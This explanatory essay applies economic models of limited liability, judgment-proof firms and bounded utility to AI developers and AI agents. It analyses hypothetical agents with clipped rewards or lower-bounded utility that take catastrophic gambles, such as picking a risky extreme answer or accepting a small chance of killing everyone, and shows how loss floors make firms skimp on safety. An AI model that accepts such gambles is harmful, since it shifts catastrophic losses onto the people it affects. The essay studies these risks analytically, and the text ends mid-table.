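# Limited liability, bounded losses and excessive risk-taking by AI developers and AI agents

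## How a floor on losses changes a gamble

Limited liability is the legal rule that people who invest in a company can lose what they put in but do not owe the company's debts. Economists have modelled one side effect since at least the 1970s, which is that a decision-maker whose own losses are capped has reason to accept gambles whose worst outcomes fall on other people. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have this protection, and bankruptcy adds to it. AI agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, can be in a formally similar position if their designers score every outcome below some point as equally bad. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and a single gamble can illustrate it.

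### The gamble

Suppose a gamble gains 1 with probability 95% and loses 1,000 with probability 5%. The units could be millions of dollars for a firm or points of reward for an agent. The gamble's expected value, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05. Anyone who would have to bear the full loss should turn it down.

Now suppose the decision-maker can lose at most 10, and someone else bears the other 990 of the loss. The gamble's expected value to the decision-maker is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45, so a decision-maker who goes by expected value accepts it. The level at which the decision-maker's own loss stops growing is called the floor, and a payoff with a floor has a truncated downside.

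Once losses reach the floor, making the disaster larger doesn't change the gamble's value to this decision-maker, which is +0.45 whether the bad outcome costs 1,000 or a million. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball making this point about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. If the company is worth $800 billion and someone sues it for $5 trillion, it is insolvent several times over, and Ball sees little incentive for any firm to avoid harm on that scale. This slightly overstates the problem, because a firm that stands to lose $800 billion has a large reason to avoid the event. But it has no further financial reason to prefer a $1 trillion catastrophe to a $5 trillion one.

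The level of the floor also matters. If the decision-maker could lose 19 instead of 10, the gamble would break even for it, and if it could lose any more, it would refuse, even though about 980 of the loss would still fall on others. A floor therefore makes only a certain range of gambles that are bad overall attractive to the decision-maker, and how wide that range is depends on the odds and on how much it can lose.

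A floor also makes variance, the spread of possible outcomes, valuable in itself. Draw the decision-maker's payoff against the true outcome and the line is flat below the floor and rises above it. Take a project with equal chances of +5 and −5, which is worth zero on average to everyone. Widen it to +50 or −50 and it is still worth zero to the world, but an owner with a floor of 10 now values it at 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 10 = +20. The widening added 45 to the owner's gain and only 5 to the owner's loss. Worsen the bad outcome to −70 and the project destroys 10 on average, while the owner's figure stays at +20. (Spread that lies entirely above the floor has no such effect, which is why small risks are mostly not the problem.)

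Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, worked this out for companies that borrow. The shareholders hold something like a call option, which is the right but not the duty to buy an asset at a set price, because they can either pay off the debt and keep the firm or leave it to the lenders. Options gain value as the spread of outcomes grows, so an owner who has already borrowed can profit by switching to a more volatile project, even one that lowers the firm's total value, provided the lenders lose more than the firm does. This is risk-shifting, in which owners choose a riskier project because they keep the gains while creditors or victims bear the losses. Jensen and Meckling compare it to playing poker on borrowed money with only a very small stake of one's own.

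The same reversal can occur in an agent with no owners or lenders. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant choosing how to answer a user. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of scoring +10 and a 10% chance of scoring −20, for an average of 7. An extreme, very detailed answer has a 95% chance of scoring +10 and a 5% chance of scoring −100, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and only 10 points to lose, the agent values the moderate answer at 8 and the extreme one at 9, so it picks the extreme one even though it was given no preference for risk. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that a floor on losses can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens.

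### Where floors come from

The most familiar floor on losses for a company's owners is limited liability. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* that a person who pays $100 for stock risks only that $100. The rule protects the shareholders, but the company is still liable for its debts up to the full value of its assets.

Insolvency sets a floor on the losses of the company itself. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. By this definition, even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the idea to the companies building the most capable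 AI, whose ability to pay effectively caps their liability and leaves victims to absorb the rest.

Abolishing limited liability would not remove this floor. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman argued for making shareholders pay for the injuries their companies cause, but they accepted that this would only lower the floor to the point where the shareholders themselves go bankrupt.

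A firm may also have more to lose than its current assets. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that owners of an insolvent firm lose its future profits as well as its assets. In the gamble above, a decision-maker with 10 in assets would refuse if ruin also cost it future profits worth more than 9. A profitable company with good prospects may therefore be much more careful than its balance sheet suggests, but a company that is likely to fail anyway has less future profit to lose.

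Legislatures also create floors on losses. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and internet platforms among the technologies that have received liability waivers in the United States. Some caps cover only the fines for breaking a statute. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that California's S.B. 53, a transparency law for advanced AI, limits financial penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This cap doesn't limit what victims could win in an ordinary lawsuit.

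Expected government rescues also put a floor on losses. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help, and they often charge nothing in advance for this protection. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard" and cites the banks that were too big to fail in 2008. An expected bailout sets a vaguer floor than a statutory cap does, because nobody knows its terms beforehand.

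An agent's floor comes from the people who specify its goals and training. Designers may clip the reward at a minimum, so that an outcome of −1,000 registers as −10. They may also end an episode (one run of the task) when the agent fails, so that later losses don't count. Jarne Ornia and colleagues combine the two. In their model, an agent with a remaining budget b receives the larger of R and −b in place of a reward R, and stops when the budget reaches zero. Their example is a trading agent whose rewards end when the company goes bankrupt, while the human who deployed it may still owe the debts. More abstractly, an agent may have a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes in order of preference, that is bounded below, meaning it never falls under some fixed value.

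The parallel between firms and agents is weak here. A firm's managers can see the floor on its losses, which depends on money and law. An agent's floor is part of the objective its designers wrote down, and only experiments can show whether a trained system actually chooses actions by that objective.

### Too little care, or the wrong project

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. People mostly use the term for insurance, but Friedman observes that judgment-proofness is the same problem, with the public in the insurer's place.

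A floor on losses can distort a party's decisions about whether to take up a risky activity and how much care to take in it. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, because others would bear most of the loss from an accident. If it does build the plant, it may also spend too little on care, which is whatever a party pays or forgoes to make an accident less likely or less severe.

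The gamble shows that correcting one of these errors may not correct the other. A precaution that cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 1% would be worth about 40 to everyone taken together, but only 0.44 to a decision-maker whose losses are capped at 10, who will skip it if it costs more than that. Even with the precaution in place, the gamble's true value is −9.01, so it is still a bad project. For an AI developer, care might mean testing a model and securing it against theft, while the choice of project is whether to train or release that kind of model at all.

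Strict liability and negligence affect these decisions differently. Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell explains that negligence gives a stronger incentive to be careful, because an injurer who meets the standard pays nothing. But negligence does little to influence the choice of project, even for a firm rich enough to pay any claim. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car.

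Strict liability puts a price on the activity itself, which is part of its appeal to people worried about AI. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would hold the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, on the ground that the law has always treated this kind of risk as abnormally dangerous. But strict liability doesn't change the floor on a company's losses, because victims can collect no more than the company has, however much a court awards.

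### What limited liability is for

Nearly every legal system gives shareholders a floor on their losses, despite the trouble floors cause, mainly because it lets large numbers of people fund risky ventures they do not run. Without it, Easterbrook and Fischel argue, the failure of any one company could take an investor's entire wealth, so each extra holding would add another risk of ruin. Sensible investors would own shares in few companies and watch them closely. They would also have to watch their fellow shareholders' wealth, because the poorer the others were, the more of an unpaid judgment they themselves would have to cover. Shares would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, and could hardly trade at a single market price.

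The drawback of unlimited liability most relevant to AI is its effect on managers. When shareholders spread their money over many companies, managers can take on any project that is worth doing on average, including high-variance ones such as developing new products. Under unlimited liability, managers would reject some of these projects as too dangerous for their investors. Removing the floor on losses would therefore stop some good gambles as well as bad ones.

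How far this justifies the rule depends on who bears the loss. Lenders, suppliers and employees choose to deal with the company and can ask for better terms if it looks risky. Jensen and Meckling likewise observe that bondholders pay less for bonds if they foresee that the owner will switch to the riskier project, so the owner bears the cost. A stranger whom the company injures had no chance to negotiate terms. Easterbrook and Fischel concede that this is a real drawback of limited liability. They think it is reduced by companies' own reasons to buy insurance, but they add that insurers exclude very large losses. An AI catastrophe would cause losses of that kind.

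They also argue that limited liability must be efficient because it has survived even though investors and lenders could easily contract around it. That seems a fair point about lenders, but it is a weak argument for accident victims, who sign no contracts. Hansmann and Kraakman think the standard defences fail for this group. They would make shareholders liable for unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings, while keeping limited liability against claims by lenders and other contractual creditors. They don't consider the question settled, because the merits depend on facts that are hard to establish. Easterbrook and Fischel, who defend limited liability, likewise say that judging the remedies would require data they didn't have on how much harm it shifts onto others.

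It remains mostly an empirical question whether a floor changes what firms and agents do, by how much, and at what size of harm. Size matters because a floor has no effect on a loss too small to reach it. As yardsticks, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. On paper, the company could pay for Katrina seven times over, but the pandemic cost more than sixteen times the company's value. However, a valuation is not cash that victims could collect, and much of it might vanish on the news of a catastrophe, so the floor probably takes effect at losses well below $965 billion.

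## Economic models of firms that cannot lose more than they own

A firm that could pay for only part of an accident still has some reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on what the firm owns and how much safety its money can buy. Shavell combined these quantities in a short model that is still the usual starting point for work on judgment-proof firms.

### How much a firm spends on care

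In the model, a firm might cause one accident, which would do a fixed amount of harm, h. The firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x)h, the spending on care plus the expected harm. This total is lowest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm rich enough to pay any claim bears this total itself, so self-interest leads it to choose the amount of care that minimizes it.

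A poorer firm has less to lose from an accident. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, model the firm as minimising x + p(x)L, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and L is the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is less. The firm stops spending once another dollar of care reduces its expected liability by less than a dollar, even if it would reduce the expected harm to victims by several.

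Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and its probability is 0.1e^(−x) when the firm spends x billion dollars on care (e is about 2.718). With no care the risk is 10%, and each billion spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk. A fully liable firm minimises the sum of its spending on care and the expected harm, which is x + 10e^(−x) in billions of dollars. The minimum is where 10e^(−x) = 1, so x is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.30. The firm spends $2.3 billion, the risk falls to 1%, and the expected harm is $1 billion.

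If the firm instead has only $20 billion in assets, it minimises x + 2e^(−x), so it chooses x = 0.69 and leaves a risk of 5%. Expected harm rises from $1 billion to $5 billion. The firm saves $1.61 billion on care but adds $4 billion to the expected losses of other people and its own owners. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what happens as the firm gets richer or poorer.

| Firm's assets ($bn) | Spending on care ($bn) | Risk of accident | Expected harm ($bn) | Care plus expected harm ($bn) |
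|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 5% | 5 | 5.69 |
| 50 | 1.61 | 2% | 2 | 3.61 |
| 100 or more | 2.30 | 1% | 1 | 3.30 |

A firm with $10 billion or less spends nothing on care. Shavell proves more generally that, under strict liability, care is zero when assets are low enough and then rises with them. Owners therefore have a reason to shield assets from liability, and Miceli and Segerson mention that firms may be able to do so through their corporate structures. If the $20 billion firm moved its dangerous work into a subsidiary with $10 billion, and courts respected the separation, spending on care would fall to zero and the risk would double.

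Once the potential harm exceeds the firm's assets, a larger harm does not make the firm spend more on care. If the accident would do $1 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion, the right level of care doubles to $4.61 billion, which would cut the risk to 0.1%. The firm with $20 billion still spends $0.69 billion and leaves a 5% risk, so expected harm is now $50 billion. Courts could not correct this by awarding damages above the actual harm, because the firm already cannot pay damages equal to the harm.

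The same calculation determines whether the firm starts the activity. Under strict liability, the $20 billion firm expects to bear $1.69 billion, made up of $0.69 billion spent on care and a 5% chance of losing everything, so it will go ahead with any project that brings in more than that. This includes a project worth $2 billion, which should not happen because even a perfectly careful firm would impose a total cost of $3.30 billion. A project worth $5 billion is worth doing with proper care, but with the care this firm actually takes, the total cost is $5.69 billion and the project does more harm than good.

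In this example, a negligence rule makes a firm take more care only if the firm has enough to lose. If courts set the standard of reasonable care at $2.3 billion, a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. The $20 billion firm still ignores the standard, because doing so costs it only $1.69 billion. A firm with more than about $37 billion complies, whereas under strict liability it would need $100 billion before it took that much care. For the trillion-dollar accident, the threshold for complying with the negligence standard rises to about $368 billion. The comparison also overstates the advantage of negligence, because it assumes that a court knows how much care is right, which is hard to know when nobody has much experience of the risk.

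### Betting with the creditors' money

The firm in Shavell's model is dangerous because it saves money by taking fewer precautions. A firm in debt can also be dangerous because it chooses risky investments, and its incentive to do so is clearest when it is already insolvent.

If a firm with assets of 90 and debts of 100 closes today, its creditors get 90 and its shareholders get nothing. It could instead take a bet with an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 60, which loses 15 on average. If the firm wins, it has 120, pays its debts in full and leaves 20 for the shareholders. If it loses, the creditors get the remaining 30. The bet is therefore worth 10 on average to the shareholders, who had nothing to lose. The creditors' average payment falls from 90 to 65, and their loss of 25 covers both the shareholders' gain of 10 and the bet's average loss of 15.

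Shareholders may want the bet even before the firm is insolvent. With assets of 110, their stake is worth 10 if the firm does nothing and 20 on average if it bets. They refuse only when their stake exceeds 30. When it is between zero and 30, the firm looks solvent, but its owners still profit on average from a bet that destroys value.

In this case, the shares work exactly like a call option, a comparison that Jensen and Meckling credit to the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes. The shareholders in effect hold a right to buy the firm from its creditors for 100. They use it if the firm turns out to be worth 120 and let it lapse if the firm is worth 30. Jensen and Meckling draw on the theory of risky debt in Merton (1974), *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, for the result that shares gain value as the spread of outcomes widens. In an interview, CFA Magazine's *Model Mind* (2004), Merton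 called indebted equity and a call option isomorphic, meaning that they have the same mathematical structure. Jensen and Meckling point out that using the option formulas here is a problem because they take the firm's total value as given, while owners who shift risk change that value through their choices.

Owners can also take on more risk after they have borrowed. In Jensen and Meckling's example, an owner promises lenders a safe project, sells them bonds at a price that reflects the promise, and then switches to a riskier project. Lenders who expect this will pay less for the bonds, and they can also write conditions into the contract that restrict dividends, further borrowing and reductions in working capital. Jensen and Meckling doubt that such conditions could ever be complete, because lenders who wanted full protection would more or less have to run the company themselves. They also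 quote the economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, who thought these conflicts were probably unimportant in practice, since most investments that raise a firm's value also make its debts safer. Jensen and Meckling reply that this is an empirical question.

Debt can also make owners turn down good investments, a problem that Jensen and Meckling credit to the economist Stewart Myers. Suppose the shareholders of the insolvent firm could put 5 of their own money into a project certain to add 12 to its assets. Assets would rise to 102, the creditors would be paid in full, and the shareholders would get back only 2 of their 5. They would refuse, although the project gains 7 overall. Owners of a nearly insolvent firm can see safety work the same way, because most of the benefit goes to people with claims on the firm.

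### Bankruptcy for profit

In both of these models the owners hope the firm will do well, but *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes owners who don't. Its main case is the savings and loan associations, or thrifts, American mortgage lenders that failed in large numbers in the 1980s. Economists had mostly explained the failures as gambling by owners whose depositors were insured by the government. Akerlof and Romer object that many thrifts neglected to check borrowers' information, or even to have them fill out applications, and that gamblers who wanted their loans to pay off would not have skipped these steps.

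Akerlof and Romer's explanation does not depend on uncertainty. Let V be the firm's true value and M the most that its owners can pay themselves before anyone stops them. The owners do best by running the firm well if M is less than V, but if M is greater, they do best by borrowing enough to pay themselves M and letting the firm default. Suppose a thrift is worth 10 but generous accounting lets its owner take out 15. The owner takes the 15 and then has no financial interest in the thrift's future. A deal that raised the payout by 1 and destroyed 20 of the thrift's value would be attractive, because somebody else would bear the loss. Akerlof and Romer call this "going broke for profit", as opposed to "going for broke".

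One of their cases shows how owners could raise M. In 1988, the Southmark Corporation traded a group of companies to San Jacinto Savings and Loan, a thrift it owned, for real estate. Regulators approved the swap because an investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

Looting requires a creditor who keeps lending despite losses. Akerlof and Romer argue that private lenders would stop after the first few losses, but a government that guarantees deposits can carry on for years. The model is therefore a poor fit for most companies, and accident victims don't supply cash that owners could pocket. But owners who expect a claim that would bankrupt the firm have a similar reason to pay themselves dividends early, and these payments reduce the assets that determine how much the firm spends on care.

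### Blood out of a stone

The owners discussed so far have gone by expected value. *Kinked Utility and the Demand for Human Wealth and Liability Insurance* (Sinn, 1982) shows that even a risk-averse person, who would pay something to avoid uncertainty, can lose this caution when the law or the welfare system guarantees them a minimum level of wealth. Suppose a graph shows the person's satisfaction against the wealth they would have without the guarantee. The curve is horizontal below the minimum. Above it, the curve rises and gradually flattens, as it does for any risk-averse person. The kink where the two parts join can make the person prefer a gamble to receiving its average outcome for certain, as a risk-seeker would.

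Suppose someone has $100,000, cannot be left with less than zero, and measures satisfaction by the square root of wealth. They face a 10% chance of an accident. If the accident would cost $100,000, the fair premium for full insurance is $10,000, but they would pay up to $19,000 because they are risk-averse. If the accident would cost $500,000, the fair premium rises to $50,000, but they would still pay only $19,000, because an uninsured accident still leaves them with zero. They therefore turn down fairly priced insurance and keep a gamble that loses $50,000 on average.

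Shavell reached the same result for firms and individuals with few assets. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability insurance spends 70% of the premium on covering losses that the victim would otherwise have borne.

Sinn also found that buying a little cover is never worthwhile in this position. An insurance payment goes to the victim first, so the buyer pays premiums purely for the victim's benefit unless the cover is large enough to leave some of the buyer's own wealth intact. For the $500,000 accident, the buyer starts to gain at about 89% cover. Sinn mentions Californian doctors who dropped malpractice insurance in the early 1970s, after courts sharply increased awards and premiums rose to match. Under the usual theory, bigger risks should have made them more willing to insure.

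Sinn notes that people are more likely to insure if they are richer or more risk-averse, or if the possible loss is smaller. In the square-root example, the person would buy full cover at a fair price for any loss up to $190,000. Risk aversion therefore protects other people against moderately large accidents, including some that would bankrupt the person who causes them.

Sinn later called the principle the BLOOS rule, from the saying that you can't get blood out of a stone. *The BLOOS Rule/Gamble for Resurrection*, a summary on his website, treats it as crucial to the 2008 financial crisis. On this account, banks gambled because their shareholders would collect high profits in good times and could never lose more than the capital they had put in.

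### What holds owners and managers back

These models would predict more recklessness than most companies seem to show, partly because they leave out things a firm can lose besides its present assets. The most important is probably its future profits. If the firm with $20 billion in assets also expects future profits worth $30 billion today, it stands to lose $50 billion in an accident, so it spends $1.61 billion on care and leaves a 2% risk instead of 5%. If its future profits were worth $80 billion, it would take full care against the $100 billion accident. It would still take far too little against the trillion-dollar one, leaving a 1% risk when the right level is 0.1%.

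The profits restrain the owners only if the owners would lose them in bankruptcy. Jensen and Meckling report being told that courts frequently leave shareholders with something even when the company's assets don't cover its debts. Owners who expect to keep part of a reorganised company have less reason to avoid bankruptcy.

Future profits can also encourage risk-taking in a firm that is already failing. If surviving would bring future profits worth 40, the owners of the firm with assets of 110 and debts of 100 would refuse the earlier bet, because an even chance of losing those profits costs them 20 and the bet was worth only 10 to them. The owners of the insolvent firm, with assets of 90, will lose the future profits unless they take the bet and win, so its value to them rises from 10 to 30.

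The danger of bankruptcy can cost a firm money well before it fails. Jensen and Meckling give the example of computer makers, whose customers depend on continued maintenance and software and may hesitate to buy from a company that might disappear. Executives may also demand higher pay to work there. The direct expenses of bankruptcy seem to be smaller. Jensen and Meckling cite a study of 11 railroad bankruptcies between 1930 and 1955, in which legal and professional fees averaged 2.5% of the firm's value three years before bankruptcy.

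Managers have their own reasons to keep a company out of bankruptcy. Shareholders can spread their money over many firms, but a manager usually has one job. Jensen and Meckling note that managers who could lose an unusually well-paid post in a bankruptcy, or whose skills are useful only at that company, will avoid risks that shareholders would like them to take. Akerlof and Romer say that at some thrifts with many scattered owners, managers who wanted to keep their jobs and reputations did not loot, although the owners would have made much more money if they had. Looting was easier where one person or a parent company owned the thrift and controlled its managers closely.

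This restraint is weaker when managers are also large shareholders, since they share in the gains from a successful gamble. Managers' own losses are also bounded. A manager can lose a job, a reputation and perhaps some savings, but these losses are not much larger after a $1 trillion accident than after a $100 billion one.

### When care uses up the victims' money

Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) found a further restraint on risk-taking, which arises when precautions cost money. Shavell had treated care as effort, such as staying alert while driving, which does not reduce a person's assets. Most corporate safety measures cost money, and if a firm goes bankrupt after an accident, whatever it spent on safety is no longer there for the victims to collect. The victims have in effect paid for part of the precautions, so a firm that might go bankrupt could take too much care as well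 as too little.

Miceli and Segerson explain how large this subsidy is. A firm that spends a dollar on care has a dollar less to lose in an accident. It saves that dollar only if the accident happens, so the saving averages p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, and the dollar of care costs the firm 1 − p(x) dollars on average. The subsidy is 40 cents on the dollar if the probability is 40%, and a tenth of a cent if it is one in a thousand.

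For this reason the effect is weak for rare catastrophes. In the running example, the firm with $20 billion would have only 20 − x left after spending x on care, so it minimises x + p(x)(20 − x). It therefore spends about $0.71 billion instead of $0.69 billion. The subsidy of roughly five cents on the dollar induces about $14 million of extra spending, which reduces the risk from 5% to 4.9%, when the right level is 1%. Firms in the example overspend only if their assets are between about $101.3 billion and $102.3 billion, and never by more than about $10 million. Beard's result shows that judgment-proof firms do not always take too little care, but it gives very little reason to expect enough care when an accident is unlikely and the harm would far exceed the firm's assets.

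The distinction between effort and money has also raised doubts about Shavell's preference for negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) finds that strict liability does better than negligence when care costs money. But Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces the right amount of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does.

### Unknown risks and rival firms

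The care model assumes that the firm knows the probability of an accident and how far each dollar will reduce it. A mistake about either can raise the risk more than the limit on the firm's losses does. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 billion, enough to pay for the whole accident, but believes that the risk without precautions is 1% when it is really 10%. It calculates that even the first dollar spent on care would save it no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing. The true risk stays at 10%, twice what the firm with $20 billion and accurate beliefs would leave. Full liability therefore doesn't lead a firm to reduce a risk that its managers don't believe in. Trout lists overconfidence among the distortions that can weaken care, alongside judgment-proofness, expected bailouts and competition.

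The model also has only one firm, so it can slow down to take precautions without losing customers to a rival. Suppose instead that each dollar the firm spends on care also loses it a dollar of business to a rival, so that care costs it twice as much. A fully liable firm then cuts its spending on care from $2.30 billion to $1.61 billion, which leaves a 2% risk. The firm with $20 billion cuts its spending from $0.69 billion to nothing, which leaves a 10% risk. Competition makes both firms less careful, but it raises the expected harm from the firm with $20 billion by $5 billion and from the fully liable firm by only $1 billion.

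Competition will not reliably drive out the careless firm either. Under strict liability, a company able to pay for the $100 billion accident has expected costs of $3.30 billion for care and damages. A company with $20 billion has expected costs of $1.69 billion for the same activity. If the two are otherwise equally efficient, the company with fewer assets can charge lower prices.

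## Utility functions with a lower bound

A change in the law or more capital could, in principle, increase the most a firm can lose. For an agent whose utility function is bounded below, the limit is in its own preferences. Making the agent pay in full for the harm it causes would not remove this limit, because beyond some point further losses barely reduce its utility.

### Why a lower bound leads to gambling

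Economists describe attitudes to risk by the curvature of the utility function. A function is concave if each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before, and an agent with a concave function never prefers a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain. An agent's utility function cannot be concave everywhere if the agent always prefers more to less, its losses could be of any size, and its utility has a lower bound.

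Suppose that a utility function u has a lower bound but is concave everywhere, and pick a point a where its slope is a positive number m. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so u(x) ≤ u(a) + m(x − a) for every x. As x falls towards minus infinity, the right-hand side falls without limit, so u(x) does too, which contradicts the lower bound. The function must therefore lie below a straight line joining two of its points somewhere between them, and there the agent prefers a gamble between those two points to the gamble's average outcome. The proof needs a positive slope at only one point, so it also covers functions with flat sections, such as a clipped reward or Sinn's kinked curve.

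One example is the logistic function, u(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. An agent at x = −3 has a utility of 0.047. Suppose a gamble gives it a 20% chance of returning to 0, where its utility is 0.5, and an 80% chance of falling to −100, where its utility is almost 0. The gamble's expected utility is about 0.10, twice the agent's current utility, so the agent accepts even though the average outcome is −80. It would accept any gamble with more than about a 9.5% chance of returning it to 0, however bad the other outcomes are.

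The agent would take large risks even if it weren't already in trouble. Starting from 0, it would accept a gamble with a 95% chance of gaining 0.11 and a 5% chance of losing any amount, however large.

As with a firm, a deeper floor rules out more of these gambles. Suppose an agent at 0 values outcomes in proportion down to −1 million and treats anything worse as equal to −1 million. It will accept a 5% risk of unlimited loss only for a 95% chance of gaining more than about 52,600. An agent with a deep floor is careful about most things, but a large enough finite gain would still persuade it to risk any catastrophe. The proof doesn't apply if losses have a natural limit. The square-root function used earlier for insurance is concave throughout because it is defined only down to zero wealth.

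### Why anyone would bound utility

Theorists bound utility mainly because an unbounded function lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine which option is best. The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, which gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and an agent that maximises expected utility should give up any finite prize to play once. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that the game is better than every prize it can give, so whatever the agent wins, it would rather exchange its winnings for another game.

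In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause some enormous harm by magic if you refuse. You might put the chance that the threat is real at one in a trillion, but the stranger can name a harm more than a trillion times worse than losing a wallet. A lower bound on utility protects an agent from such threats if the bound is not too low, and an upper bound does the same for extravagant promises.

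In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses "fanaticism" for the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse, and for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is even better. A designer who doesn't want strangers to manipulate an AI agent with far-fetched stories has good reason to reject fanaticism, and a lower bound is a simple way to do it.

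### What the bound costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that every solution to the problem has a drawback. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

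Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if they take every swap, and timid if they at some point refuse a vastly larger prize because it is very slightly less likely. The only way to be neither is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid exactly when its utility function has an upper bound.

A lower bound on utility makes an agent what Beckstead and Thomas call negatively timid. Such an agent will sometimes refuse to cut a possible period of suffering from a billion years to one year, because the change would raise the chance of suffering from 49.9% to 50%. If a million deaths already put its utility close to the lower bound, it could prefer a 1% chance of killing everyone to a 1.01% chance of killing a million people.

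Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about bad outcomes harder to accept than timidity about good ones. They observe that extra years of bad life don't seem to get less bad as they add up. They also give an example of how extreme the attitudes to risk become. Suppose 10^10 happy years is already close to the upper bound. A timid agent may then refuse to raise the prize for heads on a coin toss from 10^10 to 10^80 happy years if this would add one second to an hour of misery on tails. In the mirror-image case, an agent close to its lower bound would let the penalty for heads rise from 10^10 to 10^80 years of misery in return for one more second of pleasure on tails.

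A bound also makes the value of an action depend on things the agent cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if value has an upper limit, great improvements to hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could count as trivial because life went well in remote galaxies long ago. With a lower limit, further harm counts for little if the world is already bad enough. The logistic agent loses almost 0.5 of utility when it falls from 0 to −10 but only 0.00005 when it falls another 10, so it would be least careful during a disaster.

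The usual reply is that unbounded utility functions are worse. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent, given modest further assumptions, will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, and they offer no solution. They imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible but still spend nearly everything looking for one instead of building a utopia.

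They also show that an agent's utility function may lose its bound when the agent is uncertain about values. Suppose an agent is unsure which of several utility functions is right and, as some philosophers recommend, maximises a weighted sum of them. If any of the functions is unbounded, the sum is too, however small that function's weight. A designer who wants such an agent to have a lower bound on its utility would have to set one for every function in the sum.

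### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another option is to leave utility unbounded and ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas reject the simple version because it depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten happy years could be described as a single outcome with a probability of one half, or as millions of slightly different lives, each improbable enough to ignore. Their better version, tail discounting, sets aside the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes and uses them only to break ties. But this makes the threshold matter far too much, since a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

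Tail discounting also limits how much a possible catastrophe counts, but it does so by ignoring losses that are sufficiently unlikely, however large they are. With a threshold of one in 100,000, an agent would ignore a one-in-200,000 chance of human extinction. If it took 1,000 such risks and considered each one separately, it would ignore them all, even though the total risk would be about 0.5%. But it would give full weight to a 5% chance of extinction, which an agent with bounded utility might not. Tail discounting therefore lets a designer avoid Pascal's mugging while keeping the agent sensitive to the size of a disaster when the risk is a few percent.

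### Upper bounds without lower bounds

Upper and lower bounds have nearly opposite effects on behaviour, and an agent can have either without the other. The table compares four utility functions on two gambles. In the first gamble, the agent at −3 can swap what it has for a 20% chance of 0 and an 80% chance of −100. The second reverses the signs, so an agent at +3 can swap what it has for a 20% chance of 0 and an 80% chance of +100.

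| Utility function | Bounds | At −3, average outcome of gamble −80 | At +3, average outcome of gamble +80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | none | refuses | accepts |
| 1 − e^(−x) | upper only | refuses | refuses |
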